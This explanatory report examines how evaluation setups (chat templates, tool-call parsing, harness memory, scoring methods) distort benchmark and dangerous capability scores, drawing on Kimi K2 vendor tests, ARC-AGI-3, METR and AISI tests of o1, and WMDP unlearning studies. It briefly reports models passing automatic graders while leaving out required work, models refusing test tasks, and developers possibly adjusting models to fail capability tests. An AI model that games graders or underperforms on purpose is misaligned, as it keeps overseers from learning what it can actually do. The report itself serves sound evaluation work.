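If a paper omits its prompt, readers can't infer the layout, because there is no common practice. *Mind the Gap* found no consensus even on where the space before the answer belongs, and EleutherAI's harness, OLMES and Su and colleagues each treat it differently. Readers who see only "five-shot MMLU" in a report can't tell which layout the evaluation used.

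Even if a paper printed its prompt, readers would not know how the evaluator extracted the answer from the model's reply. They would also need the extraction code or, better, the saved replies, which anyone can score again, as Hugging Face did when it corrected its mathematics scores.

Not all reporting guidelines would expose such errors. Gringras and Salahshoor propose a checklist, VERSIO-AI, that adds seven kinds of detail to existing guidelines, including the exact model version, test date, prompting strategy and sampling settings. An author could report all seven and still leave a faulty answer reader undetected. The audit also describes a checklist for software engineering research in which Baltes and colleagues ask for the prompts and logs themselves, which would let others find the fault.

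Companies' average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which rates how much they disclose about their models, fell from 58 to 40 over the index's last two releases, according to figures that Gringras and Salahshoor cite.

### One model, several providers

Even a complete prompt may not determine what a model receives. Most researchers send their questions to a company's server, which wraps them in a chat template before passing them to the model. For a closed model, only the developer and perhaps a few partners run this step. Anyone can download an open-weight model, and often many companies sell access to the same one under the same name, but each sets up its own server.

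Moonshot AI, the Chinese developer of the open-weight model Kimi K2, describes the model's performance as "inconsistent across API vendors" in *K2-Vendor-Verifier Now Includes "Kimi K2 Thinking"*, and adds that customers had no easy way to check. It therefore published a test that anyone can run, *K2 Vendor Verifier*, and reported "significant differences" in how well the model called tools.

A tool call is text in which the model names a program and the values to pass to it. The server's chat template first has to describe the available tools in the layout used in the model's training. The model then writes the call, usually in a structured format called JSON, and the server has to recognize it and pass it on. If the server fails to do this, the program never runs, even though the call was correct.

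The verifier mainly reports an F1 score for whether the model calls a tool when it should, and the share of calls that follow the required structure, or schema. In an invented example, a reference server makes a tool call for 500 of 1,000 requests, and another vendor's server makes one for 450, including 430 of those 500. The F1 score is 2 × 430 / (500 + 450), or 0.91. If 45 of the vendor's 450 calls break the schema, its schema accuracy is 90%.

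These numbers tell a customer how often tool calls fail on a service that people really use, which a laboratory experiment can't. They don't reveal why. Vendors can differ in several ways at once, and finding the cause takes a rerun that changes only one of them:

| Possible cause | What happens | Rerun that would isolate it |
|---|---|---|
| Chat template | The model receives the messages or tools in an unfamiliar layout | Same server and weights, corrected template |
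| Start-of-text token | The server leaves out a special first token that the model always saw in training, or adds it twice | Same prompt with the token exactly once |
| Tool-call reader | The model writes a valid call that the server doesn't recognize | Corrected reader on the saved output |
| Quantization | The vendor stores the model's weights with fewer digits to save memory, which changes its probabilities | Same tokens, original weights |
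| Sampling settings | A higher temperature makes improbable tokens more frequent | Same tokens and weights, same temperature, several runs |

Faults in the template, the start token or the tool-call parser are formatting faults, whereas quantization alters the model itself. A low score from a heavily quantized copy may be accurate for that copy, but it is a mistake to treat it as the original model's score.

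Moonshot later widened its tests to tell some of these causes apart. According to Moonshot AI's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"*, they now include competition mathematics problems that require long replies. The company uses them to catch damage from quantization and errors in the cache of earlier computations that a server reuses, because short benchmarks miss both. A separate test with images checks how the server prepares pictures for the model. A vendor that does well on the mathematics but badly on tool calls probably has a formatting fault.

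There is also direct evidence that K2's chat template matters. *Chasing 100% Accuracy*, published by vLLM, describes an attempt to use vLLM, a popular program for running models on servers, to reproduce the near-perfect tool calling of Moonshot's own service. For each of two K2 versions, it names an update and advises users to choose copies whose chat templates date from after it. The template is a text file that comes with the model, so two people can run the same weights on the same software and still give the model different input. A paper that reports a score for "Kimi K2 on vLLM" would also have to name the template's version.

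Small differences between vendors should be interpreted more cautiously. Moonshot ran its November 2025 tests of Kimi K2 Thinking at a temperature of 1.0, at which even a single server gives different replies on different runs. A vendor's result is therefore evidence of a fault only if it differs from the official service's result by more than the official service's own results vary between runs. Moonshot also sells access to K2 and so competes with these vendors, but they can run the published test themselves and dispute the results.

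### The two ARC-AGI-3 scores

The largest recent score gap between two setups comes from ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of simple turn-based games that the ARC Prize Foundation launched in March 2026. The model gets no instructions and must work out the rules and the goal by playing. Its score depends on how many actions it needs compared with human players. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that in November 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with a setup adapted to OpenAI's models and 70.3% with the standard one.

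A difference of 30 points for one model might look like another formatting fault, but the two setups differ in what the model can remember. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had scored only 7.8% on the benchmark, and the company investigated. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) identifies two features of the standard test software at the time:

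- It deleted the model's private reasoning after every action. The model could still see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game again on each turn.
- It dropped the oldest messages once the conversation exceeded 175,000 characters, so the model also lost track of its early moves.

OpenAI kept the reasoning and replaced the deletion of old messages with "compaction", which summarizes them. GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the benchmark's public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote about a sixth as many tokens. OpenAI published no separate scores for the two changes, so this experiment doesn't show how much each contributed. The company also set its limit at 175,000 tokens instead of 175,000 characters. This added much less room than the severalfold increase it would have given for ordinary English, because most of the text in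 these games consists of grids, which OpenAI's tokenizer splits into one token per character.

According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize replied that its official scores exclude provider-specific settings to keep the comparison fair. The article also mentions a dispute over whether ARC Prize had used an older type of interface that lacked features Anthropic's interface offered. If it had, the standard setup was less neutral than it appeared.

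When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, ARC Prize ran both setups itself. In the standard one, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The other, the "Provider Adapter", preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and uses compaction. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the scores at six levels of reasoning effort, in percent:

| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter | Difference |
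|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7 | 98.6 | 35.9 |
| Extra high | 59.3 | 98.4 | 39.1 |
| High | 54.8 | 99.9 | 45.1 |
| Medium | 38.6 | 98.4 | 59.8 |
| Low | 17.5 | 98.0 | 80.5 |
| None | 35.2 | 96.7 | 61.5 |

The figures that people usually compare, 62.7% and 99.9%, are each setup's best score and come from different effort levels. At equal effort, the gap ranges from 36 to 81 points. Effort hardly affects the score with the adapter but affects it greatly with the standard setup, where the model oddly does better with no reasoning than with a little. One possible reason is that when the model doesn't reason in private, the software has no reasoning to delete, and the model may put more into its notes. ARC Prize did not test this.

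The model and the games stayed the same, which is strong evidence that the setup caused the gap. But with the adapter, the model has information that it loses in the standard setup, whereas a misplaced space changes a prompt's form and not its information. For somebody who wants to know what GPT-6 Astra can do, the ARC-AGI-3 gap is therefore a measurement artifact in the broad sense, but it is not an effect of answer formatting. It resembles the 36 points that Claude Opus 4.5 gained on CORE-Bench from better agent software.

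Which score is more useful depends on the question. The adapter's score is closer to what OpenAI's customers get, because OpenAI trains its models to keep their reasoning and runs them that way in ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex. ARC Prize wants to use the standard setup to compare models through the same minimal interface, and believes that a future artificial general intelligence should be able to solve the games under those conditions. It now publishes both scores.

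The choice of setup also changes which model ranks first. Faisal reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 leads with the standard setup, at 81.2%, 11 points ahead of GPT-6.2 Astra. Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 49.8% with that setup and 97.5% with an adapter. With adapters, the best models score so close to 100% that the benchmark barely distinguishes between them.

Both the model and the software contributed to GPT-6 Astra's 99.9%, so the title of The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* goes too far. GPT-5.6 Sol also had retained reasoning and compaction in OpenAI's experiment, and reached only 38.3%. That score is for the public games, while Astra's is for a set that ARC Prize keeps partly private, so the two aren't strictly comparable. But Astra also did far better than Sol with the standard setup, where its official score was 62.7%, compared with 7.8%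 for Sol.

Readers can easily miss the change of setup because the table in ARC Prize's *Results* doesn't label scores by setup. Its single ARC-AGI-3 column lists GPT-5.6 at 7.78% in July, which comes from the standard setup, and GPT-6 at 99.95% in September, which matches the adapter's score. The column therefore shows a rise of 92 points in two months, while the rise on the standard setup alone is 55.

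## Low scores in dangerous capability tests that came from the test setup

Developers and governments test new models for dangerous capabilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, breaking into computers or working for long periods without human control. A low score can support a decision to release a model or to do without a safeguard, so a score that understates the model's ability because of the test setup is more serious here than on a leaderboard. It is also less likely to draw complaints. Users of Qwen models protested when a leaderboard couldn't read their mathematics answers, but a developer has little reason to dispute a result that makes its model look safe.

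The best evidence that a test's setup caused a low score comes from repeating the test with one fault fixed and everything else unchanged. Few documented cases meet this standard, because in most of them the testers changed several things at once or published only the final score. The agent tests described here are from 2024, and the companies have since replaced the models, so the results show how such errors arise, not how well current models perform.

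### Failed runs that METR read one by one

In 2024, METR tested OpenAI's GPT-4o as an agent on 77 tasks in areas such as programming, cybersecurity and research. At each step, METR's software sent the model the task and a record of its actions so far, picked out the next command from the reply, ran it and added the result to the record.

One run ended because of a formatting fault. GPT-4o sometimes filled its output with long stretches of whitespace, usually without much harm. In this run it did so inside a tool call, just after describing a repair to a faulty program, and the agent could not continue. METR notes that simple error handling would have dealt with the problem. The cause is clear from the log, but METR doesn't report a rerun with error handling, so it is unknown whether the repair would have worked.

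METR also had people find the most important mistake in each of 152 failed runs. It judged 78 of these mistakes (51%) to be "spurious", meaning that better agent software or some further training would probably fix them without being tailored to the task. Another 68 (45%) seemed to be real limits of the model, and the remaining 6 needed fixes specific to the task.

Most of the spurious failures can't have been formatting faults, because bad reasoning, bad plans, submitting an answer too early, bad code and misread results accounted for 74% of all the mistakes. METR's category also covers more than measurement artifacts, since it includes failures that further training could fix, and training changes the model. The 51% is therefore an estimate of how many failures a developer or user might overcome with moderate effort, and only some of those came from the test setup.

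To check these judgments, METR took ten failed runs in which the model had jumped to a conclusion that its reasoning didn't support. METR rewound each run to that point, had the model propose several next actions, and continued with the first one that didn't contain the mistake. Four of the ten runs then succeeded. Three of the other six failed because the model got stuck repeating itself.

This is moderately good evidence that the failures were fixable, since the model and the tasks stayed the same. But people chose among the model's actions, and some of the runs might have succeeded on an ordinary second attempt. METR also took the runs from tasks where it knew spurious failures were common, so the 40% success rate does not apply to failed runs in general.

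### METR's tests of o1-preview and o1

METR had a similar problem with o1-preview, an early OpenAI model trained to reason at length before answering. OpenAI's *o1 system card* from September 2024, which describes the company's safety tests, summarizes the results. METR received an early version of the model on 26 August and o1-preview itself on 3 September, and stopped testing on 9 September.

With METR's basic agent software, o1-preview did worse than models already public. It struggled to use tools and respond to their results, although it seemed better than the public models at planning and at writing code in a single step. METR then adapted the software so that the agent chose among several options at each step and o1-preview gave advice to other models. The adapted agent did about as well as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best public model, did with the basic software.

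The same changes had smaller and mixed effects on other models, which suggests that the basic software suited o1-preview especially badly. This is good evidence that the setup lowered o1-preview's score, but much weaker evidence that answer formatting was the cause. Choosing among several options uses more computation and can prevent mistakes unrelated to formatting, and if another model carries out the advice, part of the improvement is due to that model.

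METR said it could not confidently put an upper bound on o1-preview's abilities in the time it had. The model's reasoning and planning looked strong, a little work on the agent software had raised its score substantially, and many of the remaining failures looked fixable. According to OpenAI's summary, which doesn't give a percentage, only "a small proportion" of the failures seemed to reflect fundamental limits. METR also tried the model on seven AI research tasks, and it made some real progress on two. Problems with the speed of OpenAI's service made the comparison with other models imprecise.

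METR tested a pre-release version of o1, the successor to o1-preview, and OpenAI's *o1 system card* (December 2024) reports the results. With the basic software, o1 again seemed to do worse than a public model. With adapted software that chose among six options at each step, it did better than Claude 3.5 Sonnet and about as well as people who had two hours for each task. Even then, METR estimated that around 70% of the remaining failures were probably spurious, including failures to use the provided tools correctly.

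METR also didn't know the format in which o1 had learned to call tools. It may have given the model instructions in an unfamiliar layout, much like a company that serves Kimi K2 with the wrong chat template. If METR had learned the format from OpenAI and rerun the tasks, it could have measured how much this mattered. The card reports no such test, so the share of failures caused by the tool format is unknown.

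The 70% is a judgment about failed runs, and it doesn't mean that 70% of them would have succeeded after a repair. In the GPT-4o experiment, removing one kind of mistake made only four of ten failed runs succeed. Still, an evaluator who thinks that most of a model's failures were avoidable can't treat the model's score as an upper limit on its abilities. OpenAI describes the results of its dangerous capability tests as a lower bound.

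### Tool-call faults in the joint US and UK test

The US and UK AI Safety Institutes also tested a version of o1 before its release and reported that it had "performance issues related to tool-calling and output formatting" (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024). They adjusted the prompts and added simple ways for the agent to recover from errors.

The two institutes first ran the tests on a separate set of development tasks, read the results by hand and fixed the problems they found. They then ran the full set, saw that some faults remained, went back to the development tasks, and ran everything again. The report is good evidence that o1 had formatting faults, but it doesn't show how much they lowered its scores, because all the published scores come from the repaired setup. The institutes add that a version of o1 better optimized for tool use might do better on many of the tests.

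US AISI found other faults of this kind in particular tests. In the biology tests, models could run Python programs, and a common error was failing to escape special characters in their input. US AISI adjusted the Python tool to handle such errors. In the machine learning tests, an agent that didn't submit a solution in time scored zero, so US AISI gave agents a script to check that their submission had the right format.

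The final results were mixed:

| Test | o1 | Best other model |
|---|---|---|
| US AISI, 40 hacking challenges, solved at least once in ten attempts | 45% | 35% |
| UK AISI, hacking tasks for technical non-experts, same measure | 79% | 90% |
| UK AISI, software tasks, single attempt | 50% | 67% |

On the UK tasks, o1 could have trailed because it still had some trouble with tools, because it was less capable, or, on the hacking tasks, by chance. The report's error bars can't be used to tell which, because they don't include the variation from using a different agent design. UK AISI tried only one type of agent and said it could not assess the upper limit of o1's abilities.

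For harder hacking tasks, at the level of someone starting out in cybersecurity, the report gives o1's score as 46% in a summary and 36% in the detailed results. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 46%, and the summary may have repeated that figure by mistake. There were only 13 tasks, so losing one to a formatting fault would lower the score by almost 8 points.

US AISI also tested the effect of question format by taking 200 multiple-choice questions about DNA and protein sequences from LAB-Bench, a benchmark of practical biology, and asking them again without the options. In four of the five groups of questions, o1 and the other models generally did worse without the options. Guessing and elimination had probably raised the multiple-choice scores, but strict grading also lowered the scores without options. Many of o1's wrong answers were off by one, such as "380" where the answer key had "379". A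 model that calculates 380 can still pick 379 from a list of options, but it gets no credit for 380 under strict grading. Which score is more useful depends on how exact an answer has to be in practice.

An option to abstain can also lower scores. When US AISI let models answer "insufficient information", the models attempted fewer questions than human experts did, which lowered the models' accuracy. For its main results, US AISI made the models choose an answer to every question.

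### Hacking scores that changed between two system cards

OpenAI's two cards contain one of the few published corrections to a dangerous capability score. The company tested its models on hacking contests at three levels of difficulty, with 12 attempts at each task. The table shows the percentage of tasks solved:

| Level | o1-preview, near-final version, September | o1-preview, final version, September | o1-preview, December | o1, December |
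|---|---|---|---|---|
| High school | 26.7 | 43.0 | 50 | 46.0 |
| University | 0 | 0 | 25 | 13.0 |
| Professional | 2.5 | 7.3 | 16 | 13.0 |

OpenAI attributes the new results for o1-preview to "updated evaluation methodology" and says that they differ "slightly" from the old ones. But the university score rose from zero to 25%, and the professional score more than doubled even compared with the final version in September. OpenAI doesn't explain what it changed. It may have fixed a fault, improved the prompts or replaced some tasks, so the higher scores are weak evidence of a formatting problem, though better evidence that the September scores were a poor guide to the model's limits. OpenAI rated the cybersecurity risk as low both times.

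The December card also shows o1 doing worse than o1-preview, which OpenAI attributes largely to o1-preview being better at following instructions. *The o1 System Card Is Not About o1*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes an OpenAI employee known as Roon, who said that the company ran these tests on an earlier version of o1 that followed instructions less well than the released one. The card describes the tested model as "near-final". If Roon is right, the scores could be accurate for the tested version but too low for the released one. The difference would then come from a change in the model rather than a measurement artifact, and a better prompt or answer reader would not have fixed it.

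Refusals can also lower scores. OpenAI reports that o1-preview often refused to write its own version of the company's programming interface, which lowered its score on some tests of autonomy. OpenAI also tests versions without the additional safety training, which helps to distinguish inability from refusal.

The same tests also produced falsely high scores. An automatic grader passed some attempts at the main tasks, but people who read the logs found that the models had left out major parts of the work. In several attempts, for example, the model had used an easier substitute for the language model it was supposed to set up. OpenAI did not count these as passes. An evaluator who reads only the logs of failed attempts would catch false failures but miss false passes like these.

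### Multiple-choice tests of hazardous knowledge

Some dangerous capability tests use multiple-choice questions rather than an agent. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, a set of 4,157 questions about biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemistry. Experts wrote the questions to test knowledge that is related to dangerous information but is not itself dangerous to publish. Each question has four options, like those in MMLU, and evaluators can score them in the same ways. The number of questions seems to have changed since, because *ICCU* (2026) lists 3,668, with 1,273 in biology, 1,987 in cybersecurity and 408 in chemistry. Scores from different years may therefore not cover the same questions.

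Li and colleagues argue that a model with a low score "likely" lacks the knowledge needed to help with malicious use. A high score proves less, since a model may know the facts without being able to combine them into a plan. The claim about low scores assumes that a model that knows the answer will select it. But GPT-NeoX scored near chance on easy science questions when it had to choose a letter, which shows that this isn't always true.

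The assumption is especially doubtful for models that have been through unlearning, which is further training meant to remove particular knowledge. Li and colleagues' method changes the model's internal activity on hazardous text and keeps it close to the original on harmless text. They count unlearning as successful if the WMDP score falls while scores on tests such as MMLU stay high. But a model that stops giving option letters only when the subject is hazardous would also pass this check, because its WMDP score would fall and its MMLU score would stay high.

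*Prompt Attacks Reveal Superficial Knowledge Removal in Unlearning Methods* (2025) describes one unlearned model that answered only 36.9% of the biology questions in a valid form. It got 38.7% of those right, but its overall score was 14.3% because invalid replies counted as wrong. Random guessing would have scored about 25%. The 14.3% score is therefore too low as a measure of the model's knowledge.

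Label scoring more than doubled the same model's score, to 30.2%. The model was right on 38.9% of the questions where its most probable token was an option letter, but on only 25.2% of the others, which is no better than guessing. So forcing a choice of letter removed the penalty for invalid replies but showed no sign that the model knew the answers to those questions. Either the unlearning had removed that knowledge, or it had disrupted the model so much that the letter probabilities no longer reflected it.

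A second unlearned model in the study also scored 30.2% with label scoring, but its most probable token was an option letter about 94% of the time. Label scoring alone would not distinguish this model from the first, which had mostly stopped answering in the expected form.

### Retests that may add the missing knowledge

If an unlearned model scores near chance, researchers can try to recover the knowledge. *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (Feng, Xu and colleagues, 2025) discusses earlier work by Łucki and colleagues, in which unlearning lowered a model's score on the WMDP biology questions from 64.4% to 29.9%. Brief retraining on a handful of examples from the material the model was supposed to keep brought the score back to 62.4%.

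The difference between 29.9% and 62.4% is about 400 questions. The few examples of other material used in retraining can't contain the answers to that many, so most of the knowledge was probably still in the model. This is the strongest case in this section of a low score that hid an ability. It doesn't show that the answer format caused the low score, because retraining may have repaired more than the way the model answers.

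Feng and colleagues warn that such a retest can itself raise scores. They tested a small model, Phi-1.5, on questions about invented authors. The model came out before the questions existed, so it could not have known the answers. Training it on some of the questions still significantly raised its accuracy on questions about other authors. It must have picked up patterns in the questions or answers, since the training gave it no facts about those other authors. An evaluator can estimate this effect by giving the same retraining to a model that never had the knowledge.

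Changing the prompt can also add information. In another experiment by Łucki and colleagues, a computer-optimized string of 100 tokens, placed before each question, raised an unlearned model's score to nearly 55%. Feng and colleagues compared the information in the string with the information needed to give that many correct answers. Choosing one of four options takes 2 bits, and the model's vocabulary has about 32,000 tokens, or 15 bits per token:

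- correct answers: 1,300 questions × 2 bits × 0.55 ≈ 1,430 bits
- string: 100 tokens × 15 bits ≈ 1,500 bits

The string is therefore long enough to contain the answers. This calculation shows only what is possible, and the optimization used fewer than ten questions. To test the idea, Feng and colleagues trained a copy of a small Llama 3.2 model on the test questions and used it to find a string that raised the original model's score from 39.9% to 53.8%. The setup was artificial, because an ordinary evaluator would not train a model on the test first, but the result shows that a prompt can pass on information about the answers.

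An ordinary layout change carries much less risk of this. Moving a line break or asking for the answer letter in a different way adds no information about biology, so a large rise in the score would be much easier to interpret.

The scoring method can decide whether unlearning seems to have worked. Feng and colleagues found that an optimized string brought the unlearned model almost back to its original accuracy when they compared the probabilities of the option letters, but helped very little when they used the text of the answers instead. An evaluator who used only the text could conclude that the knowledge was gone, even though scoring by letters would lead them to conclude that it was still there.

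Some newer studies therefore use more than one format. *Unlearners Can Lie* (2026) asks unlearned models about the removed material in six formats, one of which changes the line breaks. Each question has a fifth option, "I don't know", and another format reminds the model to choose it when unsure. The model can then admit ignorance directly, and the evaluator doesn't have to infer it from a wrong letter or an unreadable reply. *Deep Ignorance* (2025), a study of models trained without hazardous texts, uses OpenAI's o3 to find the WMDP biology questions that still make sense without their answer options. Without the options, a model doesn't need to answer with a letter and can't find the answer by elimination.

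Researchers also disagree about what a WMDP score should measure. Li and colleagues describe it as a measure of hazardous knowledge, whereas *ICCU* describes it as a measure of whether a model can be prevented from disclosing that knowledge. A model that refuses every question discloses nothing but may still contain the knowledge. Refusal may be enough if it is hard to get around and people can use the model only through a company's website, but the remaining knowledge matters more if anyone can download and retrain the model.

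### How far results from ordinary benchmarks carry over

Results from MMLU should carry over fairly well to WMDP, because they have the same structure and evaluators can score them with the same programs. If a misplaced space lowers a model's MMLU score by a point or two, it would probably do the same on questions about virology. This is an inference, however, because most of the experiments on spaces, separators and scoring methods use general knowledge and reasoning tests. *Models Know Models Best* (2026), for example, compares letters with the cloze format on 22 models, using benchmarks such as MMLU and HellaSwag. The closest match is the study of cybersecurity questions by Berriche and colleagues, but those questions test professional knowledge rather than the ability to cause harm.

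The inference is much weaker for long agent tasks. An agent writes its commands freely, so scoring doesn't involve comparing the probabilities of " D" and " B", and an effect measured that way has no direct equivalent in these tasks. The formatting problems that matter here include tool calls that the software can't read, replies that end too early, and final answers in the wrong place.

Such faults can be rare and still do great damage, because an agent has many chances to make them. Suppose that 1% of a model's tool calls are unreadable and that a single unreadable call ends the run. The chance of getting through 100 calls is then

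0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37,

so the agent would fail almost two thirds of the time even if its plan were perfect. If the software reports the error and lets the model try again, the same fault costs about one call in a hundred and hardly affects the result. A percentage from a multiple-choice benchmark can't predict which of these will happen, since the outcome depends on the agent software.

Repeated attempts help with random faults but not with consistent ones. If a random formatting error ruins half of the attempts at a task that the model could otherwise always solve, its success rate is 50% for a single attempt and 99.9% for at least one success in ten. If the software can never read the model's tool calls, all ten attempts fail. The model then gets the same score as one that can't do the task, and evaluators can tell the two apart only by reading the logs or rerunning the test with different software.

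## How a dangerous capability protocol can guard against false low scores

Gekker, Segal and colleagues (2025) point out in *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* that missing a dangerous capability can lead to a risky decision, while an overly strict test can lead to unnecessary limits on a useful model. False alarms may also make people lose trust in the test and ignore it when a real risk appears.

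On a leaderboard, false low and false high scores do roughly equal harm. Both misrank models, and a corrected score repairs most of the damage. But a developer that releases a dangerous model because of a false low score may be unable to undo the mistake. Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024) note in *Safety case template for frontier AI* that nobody can effectively withdraw an openly released model, because people can copy and share it.

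The difference in cost determines how sure an evaluator has to be before relying on a low score. Let p be the probability that a model with a low score has the dangerous capability anyway, M the cost of missing it, and D the cost of unnecessary precautions. Relying on the low score is the cheaper choice only if

p × M < (1 − p) × D, which means p < D / (M + D).

If the two errors are equally harmful, p can be as high as 50%. If a missed capability does 20 times as much harm as unnecessary precautions (an invented ratio), p has to be below 1/21, or about 5%. Nobody can measure M for a catastrophe that hasn't happened, but the formula shows why a score that is good enough for a ranking may be a poor basis for a release decision.

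False high scores do less harm if the first response to them is cheap. In its example protocol for testing autonomous AI, METR suggests setting very cautious thresholds. When a model crosses one, the developer would often pause and build better tests instead of paying for measures against a risk that may not exist. METR acknowledges that a developer under pressure could design the new tests to give the result it wants. Gekker and colleagues want the people involved to agree on thresholds while they design the test, so that they don't debate them after the results are in.

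### METR's elicitation guidelines

In March 2024, METR published guidelines for getting a model to show its full abilities in dangerous capability tests. METR wants the score to reflect what the model could do after moderate further work, without making the evaluator do all that work. Somebody might retrain a stolen model, and users of a public service will try many prompts. A developer might also have adjusted the model so that it fails the test tasks but keeps most of its abilities.

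The procedure starts with basic elicitation. The evaluator gives the model at least some training in following instructions and using tools. The agent software has to let the model reason in writing, use a command line and manage tasks too long for it to process at once. If there are several versions of the model or the software, the evaluator uses the best one. The model should reliably use its tools in the correct format and be no worse than earlier models at basic agent skills. With METR's basic software, o1-preview would probably not have met this condition.

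The evaluator then runs the model on practice tasks, finds out why it fails, and sorts the failures into three classes:

| Class | Meaning | Example | In the final test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spurious | Unrelated to the model's underlying ability, with a small fix that works for almost any task | The agent software cuts off part of the instructions | Fix it |
| Real | No obvious fix | The model reasons wrongly about a difficult technical concept | Leave it as a failure |
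| Trade-off | An easy fix for one task may cause failures on others | The agent checks every step so carefully that it runs out of tokens | Fix it as if it were spurious, or work on it in practice and leave what remains |

Most formatting faults are spurious under these definitions. METR's examples include a model that doesn't follow a simple format, a prompt that explains a tool's syntax incorrectly, a scoring program that makes mistakes, and ethical refusals, which a little training would probably remove. When the cause is the model's behaviour and not a bug, METR expects the same mistake to recur, mostly in the same direction, and expects an attentive non-expert to be able to spot and correct it.

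On the practice tasks, the evaluator has to fix every spurious failure. For the other two classes, the evaluator only has to address all the major types, or the five most important ones if new types keep emerging. The evaluator then runs the final test on separate tasks. If spurious failures appear there too, the evaluator can fix the fault and rerun the task, repair the run and continue from that point, or count the run as a success.

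A third party can read the transcripts of the final test and confirm that each failed run has an explanation and an acceptable reason to remain a failure. Read literally, METR's list of acceptable reasons includes any failure that never occurred on the practice tasks, although the main procedure requires the evaluator to fix all spurious failures in the final test. This is a gap, because a rare formatting fault could easily occur for the first time in the final test.

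METR also wants evaluators to run the whole procedure on a reference model, such as GPT-4, and check that its score is about what they expect. At the end, they write a report explaining every run that scored below the maximum. They also declare that they know of no easy way to improve the tested model's performance dramatically. Ideally, another team later tests this claim by trying to do so.

METR describes these recommendations as "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses only" and had not yet run a full evaluation with them. On the page that presents the guidelines, METR labels the collection version 0.1 and lists several weaknesses. The process is labour-intensive. The score can be too low if a fixable limitation never shows up as a specific failure, and too high if the evaluator treats real failures as spurious.

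In METR's later test of GPT-4o, four of ten repaired runs succeeded. This supports the idea that some spurious failures hide an ability, but it also shows that a run may have other problems. Faults can also remain in METR's own tasks. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) mentions a scoring bug in METR's HCAST tasks that led to a 16% underestimate for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

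### Rerunning a failure or counting it as a success

Whether an evaluator reruns a repaired task or simply counts it as a success can decide the result. Suppose a model passes 20 of 100 tasks, and the evaluator judges 30 of the 80 failures to be spurious. After repairs, the model passes 12 of those 30 tasks, which raises its score to 32%. Counting all 30 as successes would have raised it to 50%.

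| Treatment of the 30 spurious failures | Tasks passed | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Leave them as failures | 20 | 20% |
| Fix the faults and rerun the tasks | 20 + 12 | 32% |
| Count them as successes | 20 + 30 | 50% |

If the developer has promised extra safeguards for any model that reaches 40%, only the last rule triggers them. METR's guidelines allow either of the last two rules.

Counting spurious failures as successes assumes that nothing else would have gone wrong in those runs, so 50% is an upper limit on the repaired score. Rerunning them gives a better estimate but takes more work. An evaluator who can't rerun them can still report that the repaired score would be between 20% and 50%. That range shows that the model would stay below a 60% threshold, but not whether it would reach a 40% threshold, which would take 20 successes in the 30 repaired runs.

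Even 32% is not safely below the threshold, because on 100 tasks this score has a standard error of 4.7 points and a 95% confidence interval of about 23% to 41%. Under METR's example protocol, an evaluator who needs to be 95% confident that a model is below a threshold should repeat all the tasks until the whole interval is below it, or else treat the model as above it. By that standard, the invented model has not yet passed under either rule. Repeating the tasks may not be enough, because it reduces the uncertainty from variation between runs but not the uncertainty from having only 100 tasks.

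### Evaluator discretion and overfitting

When spurious failures count as successes, the score depends heavily on who classifies them. If the evaluator in the example had called only 15 failures spurious, the score would have been 35%, below the threshold. A company that tests its own model has an interest in a score below the threshold.

METR tries to limit this by forbidding evaluators to use their discretion over reruns and exclusions to lower the total score. If the score is significantly lower afterwards, METR treats that as evidence of gaming. It also requires more than a high score before an evaluator excludes a task as memorized. There must be specific evidence, such as long verbatim quotations from an existing solution. But these rules can't catch an evaluator who labels a spurious failure as real, so someone independent has to read the failed runs.

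Too much work on the practice tasks can also distort the result. A prompt that an evaluator has refined on a few dozen tasks may help little on other tasks, or even lower the agent's scores on them. METR considers it a warning sign if an agent scores much higher on the practice tasks than on the final test, and recommends also testing an agent that is less closely fitted to the practice tasks.

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, published the guide *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* in 2026. The guide recommends that evaluators explore with two to five questions, tune their prompts and settings on 70% to 80% of the questions, and keep the remaining 20% to 30% for the final score. It says they should not look at the final questions while tuning, and calls failing to keep the data separate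 one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation.

This separation makes the final score less precise. With 100 tasks, only 20 to 30 are left for the final score, and a score of 32% on 25 tasks has a standard error of 9.3 points, twice as large as on 100. The guide calls its percentages a rule of thumb and says that a large set of questions can use a smaller share for tuning.

The guide's rule is also hard to combine with METR's permission to fix spurious failures in the final test, since an evaluator who fixes them has looked at the final tasks. That matters little if the fault would affect any task. For example, repairing a program that couldn't read the model's tool calls gives away no answers. Adding a sentence to the prompt is riskier because it may contain a hint. The US and UK AI Safety Institutes reduced this risk in their test of o1 by making repairs on separate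 development tasks. If evaluators publish the scores from before and after such repairs, readers can see how much the repairs changed them.

### Six checks for formatting faults

The documented faults suggest six checks, most of which cost little compared with the test itself. Each can miss something:

| Check | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Store the exact tokens that the model receives and writes | A stray space, a wrong chat template, a missing start token | Grading errors, and changes that a company's server makes out of the evaluator's sight |
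| Score the same questions in two ways | Knowledge that the model can't express in one format | A fault that affects both, as probably happened to GPT-OSS 20B on RedSage-Bench |
| Repeat the test with several templates | A layout that suits the model badly | A fault that all the templates share |
| Count unreadable replies separately from wrong ones | Refusals, and answers that the extraction program can't find | Replies from which the program extracts the wrong answer |
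| Ask easy questions in the same format | A setup in which the model can hardly answer anything | Faults that affect only long replies or hazardous subjects |
| Read failed runs | Faults that nobody expected | Rare faults, and faults that look like ignorance |

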